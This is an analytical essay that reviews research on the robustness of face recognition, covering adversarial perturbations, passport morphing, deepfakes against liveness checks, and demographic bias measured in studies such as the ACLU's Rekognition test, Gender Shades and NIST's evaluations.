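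Some systems resist attacks by accident, because a perturbation calculated for one crop of a face may fail on another. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the face detector and kept the recognition network the same. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker and the target system used the same detector. When the detectors differed, the success rate fell to as little as 22 percent, although it stayed above 90 percent for many pairs.

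This protection also weakens once the attacker expects it. When Croft and colleagues calculated the perturbation over several detectors and image sizes at once, the success rate of an attack called LowKey against the most resistant detector rose from 66 to 90 percent. LowKey is a privacy tool that lets people alter their own photographs so that face recognition can't identify them. Its users are adversaries in the survey's terms, though many people would sympathise with their aim.

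### Morphing and retouching

Unlike most perturbations, a passport morph is meant to make a single photograph match two people. In *The Magic Passport* (2014), Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni first showed that commercial face recognition systems are vulnerable to morphed faces. If an office issues a passport with a blend of two people's faces, both may be able to travel on it. The document is genuine and the traveller shows the camera a real face, so there is no presentation attack for PAD to detect. The best time to stop the attack is when the office accepts the photograph.

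The survey's figures concern a different use of morphing. Majumdar, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Face Recognition via Partial Tampering of Faces*, blended pairs of faces and also replaced single regions of one face with those of another. According to Singh and colleagues, both OpenFace and VGG-Face lost at least 30 percent of their performance, and blending and replacing the eye region did the most harm. That agrees with the 2018 experiment, in which covering the eyes lowered the performance of all five systems more than any other distortion on MEDS. These losses show that tampering can prevent a match, but not how often one photograph would match both of its contributors, which is the figure a passport office needs.

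Another study by the group used the messaging app Snapchat to make videos of 129 people with their faces altered. Singh and colleagues report that neither a commercial system nor the iPhone's built-in face unlocking could withstand these images. They give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the phone failed.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a detection network on each image together with a filtered copy that keeps only fine detail, where splicing is likely to leave traces. Printing and scanning a photograph can blur these traces, which matters wherever applicants submit prints. Majumdar and colleagues mention an earlier detector for both digital morphs and printed and scanned ones, and a method by Ferrara's team for undoing the blend.

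Retouching changes a face without adding anyone else's features. Bharati and colleagues, including Singh and Vatsa, found in 2016 that it could reduce a commercial system's matching accuracy by up to 25 percent, though the survey gives no average. The same team's detector identified every retouched image in an existing set of make-up edits, but this may mean only that those edits were easy to recognise. The researchers later built a larger database covering more demographic groups.

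If someone uses a retouched portrait on an identity document, the system may fail to recognise them. The issuing office can avoid this problem and most morphs by photographing applicants itself.

### Deepfakes and remote identity checks

The survey has only a few sentences on faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Despite the name, it is not an adversarial attack in itself. Singh and colleagues mention a face-swapping system whose fakes even people struggle to spot, and one detector of synthetic faces from their own group. They do not report how often deepfakes defeat face recognition.

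Banks and other services now check many customers' identities over video. India's Ministry of Home Affairs warned in a June 2026 advisory that criminals may use deepfakes to defeat face authentication, liveness checks and video-based identity checks for new accounts, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). They may get the footage by persuading victims to blink, turn their head or speak during deceptive video calls or fake job interviews.

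Many liveness checks require those actions. A printed photograph can't perform them, but a deepfake built from such footage can. If the attacker feeds the fake video straight into the service's data stream, no paper or screen appears before the camera, so a detector trained to find moiré patterns or flat surfaces may miss it. Remote checks therefore need to detect both digital and physical fakes, and researchers have built unified detectors to do this since the survey. The ministry also recommends that services add deepfake detection when they enrol customers.

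The advisory shows official concern but does not measure how often these attacks succeed. Its warning is based on "observed threat trends", and the advisory states that it does not imply a weakness in any particular service.

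## Demographic bias as a failure of robustness

Singh and colleagues treat demographic bias as a source of error comparable to an attack, but unintentional. If few of the people in a network's training images are Black, or few are children, the network may confuse two members of that group or fail to match two photographs of the same person.

If this account is right, networks should perform worst on the groups least represented in their training data, and a good test of robustness should reveal both bias and weakness under attack. The survey offers some evidence about training data, most of it from one study, but leaves the robustness test to future research.

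### Rekognition and Gender Shades

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, on the US Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with arrest photographs of other people (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU compared all 535 members with 25,000 arrest photographs at Rekognition's default settings, and the test cost $12.33.

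Singh and colleagues add that people of colour made up 20 percent of Congress but almost 40 percent of the false matches. That implies that about 11 of the 107 members of colour were falsely matched (10 percent), compared with 17 of the other 428 (4 percent). Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but 11 people are too few to measure it precisely.

Amazon objected that the ACLU's test used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80 percent, whereas Amazon recommends 99 percent where accuracy matters most (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). Amazon then ran a similar search at 99 percent against more than 30 times as many faces and misidentified no member of Congress (Biometric Update, *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*).

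The survey leaves out this reply, which shows that the number of false matches depends heavily on the setting. The reply doesn't settle the question of bias, because a test with no errors can't show which group would suffer most from errors.

The survey's other outside evidence is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classify gender from a photograph, using a new set of photographs labelled by skin colour on a six-point scale. The programs did worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. However, face recognition compares two photographs, and a program that mistakes a woman for a man in both could still match them correctly.

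### Own-race bias

People tend to recognise faces of their own race more easily than faces of other races. *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2019), by four of the survey's five authors, tested whether networks have the same bias. It reported 36 experiments on four networks, 24 on race and 12 on age.

In the most direct test, they trained the LightCNN-9 network from scratch on only white faces or only Black faces, then tested it on new people of both races. The table gives the genuine accept rate (GAR) at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 percent.

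| Training faces | GAR on white faces | GAR on Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black | 28.9% | 84.3% |

The differences are very large, but race is not the only possible cause. All the white faces came from one database, CMU Multi-PIE, and all the Black faces came from another, MORPH, so testing a network on the other race also meant testing it on photographs from another source. Even if both databases had contained people of the same race, a network might have done better on the one it was trained on.

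Nagpal and colleagues checked this with a third dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a set of photographs from the internet. On its white faces, the network trained on Black faces did about 22 percent worse than the one trained on white faces. In the original test it had done 64 percent worse, a gap of 50 percentage points. Race therefore seems to matter, but much of the original gap may come from the photographs. The paper gives no equivalent figure for RFW's Black faces.

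The number of people in each training set makes the check somewhat more convincing. The researchers trained on 70 percent of the people in each database, which is about 7,300 people from MORPH but only 235 from Multi-PIE. Training on more people should have helped the MORPH network with faces it had not seen, yet it did worse than the Multi-PIE network on white people. However, the Multi-PIE photographs varied in lighting and expression, which may have prepared that network better for pictures from the internet.

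The other three networks provide cleaner evidence because their developers had already trained them on 10 million or more images of celebrities and other people, and the test photographs for both races came from RFW.

| Pre-trained network | GAR on white faces (RFW) | GAR on Black faces (RFW) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90.6% | 77.3% |
| SENet50 | 90.4% | 76.4% |
| LightCNN-29 | 82.1% | 58.2% |

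ResNet50 rejected 22.7 percent of genuine pairs of Black faces and 9.4 percent of genuine pairs of white faces. Nagpal and colleagues attribute such gaps to the amount and variety of training data. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the racial mix of the large training sets, so their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

They also mapped which parts of a face each network relied on. The network trained on white faces used mainly the eyes, while the one trained on Black faces used the nose, lips and chin more. A network trained on both groups used all of these regions. The team compares this with studies of how people describe faces of their own race. The maps may help explain the drop in accuracy, but they could also reflect differences in lighting and expression between the two databases.

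### Own-age bias

The pre-trained networks performed worst on children. ResNet50 and SENet50 had genuine accept rates below 45 percent for people under 15, compared with 81 to 83 percent for ages 15 to 32 and 76 to 78 percent for people 33 and over. LightCNN-29's rates for the same three groups were 30.5, 54.5 and 66.0 percent.

Nagpal and colleagues call this own-age bias, but their evidence for it is less direct than their evidence for own-race bias. They trained a separate network on each age group and tested it only on that group. To show own-age bias, they would also have needed to test each network on the other age groups. Without that comparison, they cannot rule out that children's faces are harder to match, perhaps because they change quickly as children grow.

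According to the survey's abstract, age and gender affect modern algorithms, but this study covers race and age. The survey's only specific result on gender comes from *Gender Shades*, which did not test face recognition.

### Can a robustness score reveal bias?

The survey called for a measure of robustness that would also show whether an algorithm is biased. A later study from Singh and Vatsa's group supports part of that idea. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, took networks with almost equal accuracy across groups and distorted one photograph in each pair. They summarised the result as a degree of bias:

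degree of bias = standard deviation of accuracy across groups

A value of zero means equal accuracy across groups. For two groups, the paper's formula gives the difference in accuracy divided by √2. The table shows four of the paper's results on MORPH at a FAR of 1 percent, with the groups in the order named.

| Distortion and network | Groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Degree of bias after |
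|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy blur, LightCNN-29 | Men / women | 100% / 99.83% | 84.70% / 72.27% | 8.79 |
| Double brightness, ArcFace | Lighter / darker skin | 99.97% / 99.93% | 43.83% / 85.50% | 29.47 |
| Nose covered, SENet50 | Lighter / darker skin | 98.53% / 99.27% | 77.16% / 55.36% | 15.41 |
| Black and white specks on 9% of pixels, ArcFace | Men / women | 99.90% / 99.66% | 3.66% / 3.66% | 0.00 |

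The blur result is the best evidence for the survey's proposal. On clear photographs, LightCNN-29 was almost perfect for both men and women, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found hardly any bias. Blurring the photographs revealed a gap of more than 12 points. This matters for surveillance cameras, whose pictures are often blurred.

The results on skin colour show why a single score is not enough to measure bias. Brightening impaired recognition far more for lighter-skinned faces, probably because it turned much of the skin pure white and erased its detail. Covering the nose impaired recognition more for darker-skinned faces. A tester who averaged the results from both conditions could conclude that the network treats the two groups alike, even though each group has a serious problem in one of them.

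The last row shows that the degree of bias is a flawed measure on its own, because it can improve when a system becomes useless. With specks on 3 percent of pixels, ArcFace's accuracy was 71.70 percent for men and 55.86 percent for women, and its degree of bias was 11.20. With specks on 9 percent, it failed on almost everyone and its degree of bias fell to zero.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found the same problem in general AI models that take both pictures and text. They asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photographs were to show the same person. On RFW, the model whose false match rates varied least between groups had an equal error rate of 49 percent, which is little better than guessing. The group with the highest error also depended on the benchmark. African faces fared worst on RFW with all eight usable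 models, but white faces fared worst on IJB-C with five of the eight.

A better measure would report robustness separately for each group. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, proposed one for classifiers, which sort images into categories. It uses the distance from an image to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer. For a group P and a change of size τ, they define:

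robustness bias = | share of P farther than τ from the boundary − share of everyone else farther than τ |

Both shares count only images that the classifier gets right. In their illustration, two classifiers are 100 percent accurate. A small change alters the first classifier's answer for 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, and the second's answer for 30 percent of both. Only the first has robustness bias, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

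Nanda and colleagues estimated these distances for networks that predict age from a photograph. Images of Black people tended to be closer to the boundary than other images in every network they tested, and images of Asian people tended to be farther away. A version for face verification could measure how much an image must change before a pair's score crosses the threshold. This would be close to what Singh and colleagues asked for, although a tester would still have to choose the groups and the kinds of change.

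### Why balanced training data leave a gap

If under-representation causes bias, adding more faces from neglected groups should reduce it. The survey describes several other remedies, such as training a network to discard information about race or gender, or giving rare kinds of face more weight during training. Those methods were for classifying or detecting faces. In face recognition, networks that discard race and gender often become less accurate because these traits help to tell people apart, as Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

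Linghu and colleagues also explain why balanced data may not be enough. Balancing the training set can give each group the same average similarity score between strangers, but a secure system sets its threshold so high that only the rare high scores cause false matches.

Suppose that similarity scores between images of different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in two groups, but with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one and 0.12 in the other. At a threshold of 0.2, the false match rates are 2.3 and 4.8 percent, a ratio of about 2. At 0.4, the rates are about 3 and 43 in 100,000, a ratio of nearly 14. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates.

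Linghu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a dataset with equal numbers from four ethnic groups and on a larger, unbalanced one. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors.

| Training data | Test set | GAR | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
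| Balanced | RFW | 74.1% | 0.637 | 0.135 |
| Unbalanced | RFW | 78.5% | 0.637 | 0.064 |
| Balanced | BFW | 76.6% | 0.440 | 0.198 |
| Unbalanced | BFW | 74.9% | 0.820 | 0.135 |

On BFW, a test set balanced by gender and ethnicity, balanced training nearly halved the inequality in false matches but left a large gap. On both test sets, missed matches were more unequal after balanced training. The training sets also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, but it does show that balance alone doesn't eliminate the inequality.

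During training, their own method finds the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group and pushes their feature vectors apart. With a larger network, it reduced the inequality in false matches on BFW from 0.641 to 0.344 and slightly raised the GAR. On RFW, with the smaller network, the inequality fell only from 0.637 to 0.577. The published RFW scores rise in steps of about 0.06, as they would if 11 false matches were divided among four groups. If there were only 11, the improvement could amount to one false match moving from one group to another.

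The study gives a further reason to distrust the degree of bias as a measure. When the team used a larger network without their method, the standard deviation of accuracy on RFW fell from 0.93 to 0.67, but inequality in false matches rose from 0.637 to 0.879. The team calculated accuracy using each group's ideal threshold, whereas a real system normally uses one threshold for everybody.

US government tests also use a single threshold for each algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results date from March 2025, compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth at a threshold that gives 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an example from an earlier NIST report in which the same threshold gave one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. The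 rate for the women was roughly 700 times as high, but the two groups differ in sex and age as well as origin.

The survey's comparison of demographic bias with attacks has limits. A robustness test can simulate the blur or bad lighting that may cause a missed match, but NIST finds that false matches come mainly from similarity between faces and occur even in pristine images. To find bias in false matches, a tester has to compare many similar people within each group.

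### Do fairness and robustness conflict?

The survey assumes that a more robust system will also be less biased. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that the two goals can conflict. In their simplest case, a classifier uses one number per person to predict which of two equally large groups the person belongs to. Each group's numbers follow a bell curve, with an average of −1 and a spread of 1 in the first group, and an average of 1 and a spread of 5 in the second.

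The classifier assigns everyone above a threshold to the second group. For averages μ₋ and μ₊ and a spread of K in the second group, the threshold that gives both groups the same error rate is:

equal-error threshold = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) / (K + 1) = −1 + 2/6 ≈ −0.67

The most accurate threshold is about 0.79. The last column below shows the average error if an attacker can move each number by 0.1 in the harmful direction.

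| Threshold | Error, first group | Error, second group | Average error | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (most accurate) | 3.6% | 48.4% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| −0.67 (equal errors) | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 39.2% |

The attack adds 0.8 points to the average error at the first threshold and 2.3 points at the second. Equalising the errors moves the threshold into the crowded centre of the first group, where a small change is enough to misclassify many people. Tran and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks that classify faces by ethnicity. Penalising unequal errors during training made the networks up to 9 percent more likely to change a correct answer under attack.

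The proof has an important limit for face recognition because it assumes that everyone in the first group has one correct label and everyone in the second has the other. In verification, every group has both same-person and different-person pairs. The example also achieves equality mostly by making the better-served group's error ten times as high. A network that learned to distinguish the worse-served group's faces better could reduce the gap without increasing the other group's error.

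Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, argue that robustness and fairness can support each other, but their question differs from that of Tran and colleagues, who asked whether equalising errors on ordinary images makes a model easier to attack. Chai and Wang asked whether a model that resists attacks on its accuracy also resists attacks on its fairness, which try to widen the gap between groups.

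Such attacks can be effective. Chai and Wang trained a network on celebrity face data to predict gender, and its true positive rates for young and older people differed by 0.03. A small perturbation increased the difference to 0.86.

An attack on fairness pushes predictions up for the favoured group and down for the other, while an attack on accuracy pushes each prediction away from the correct answer. For some people, both attacks push the prediction in the same direction, so training against one directly helps against the other. For the rest, Chai and Wang prove that protection carries over from similar people in the other group. This guarantee is weaker when the groups' data are less alike, so it may offer the least protection when demographic differences are large.

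In their experiments on four datasets, training on perturbed examples made both accuracy and fairness more resistant to attack, and adding a fairness constraint helped further. Without perturbed examples, the constraint did not protect against attack. This fits Tran and colleagues' warning that a model can treat groups equally on ordinary images and still be fragile.
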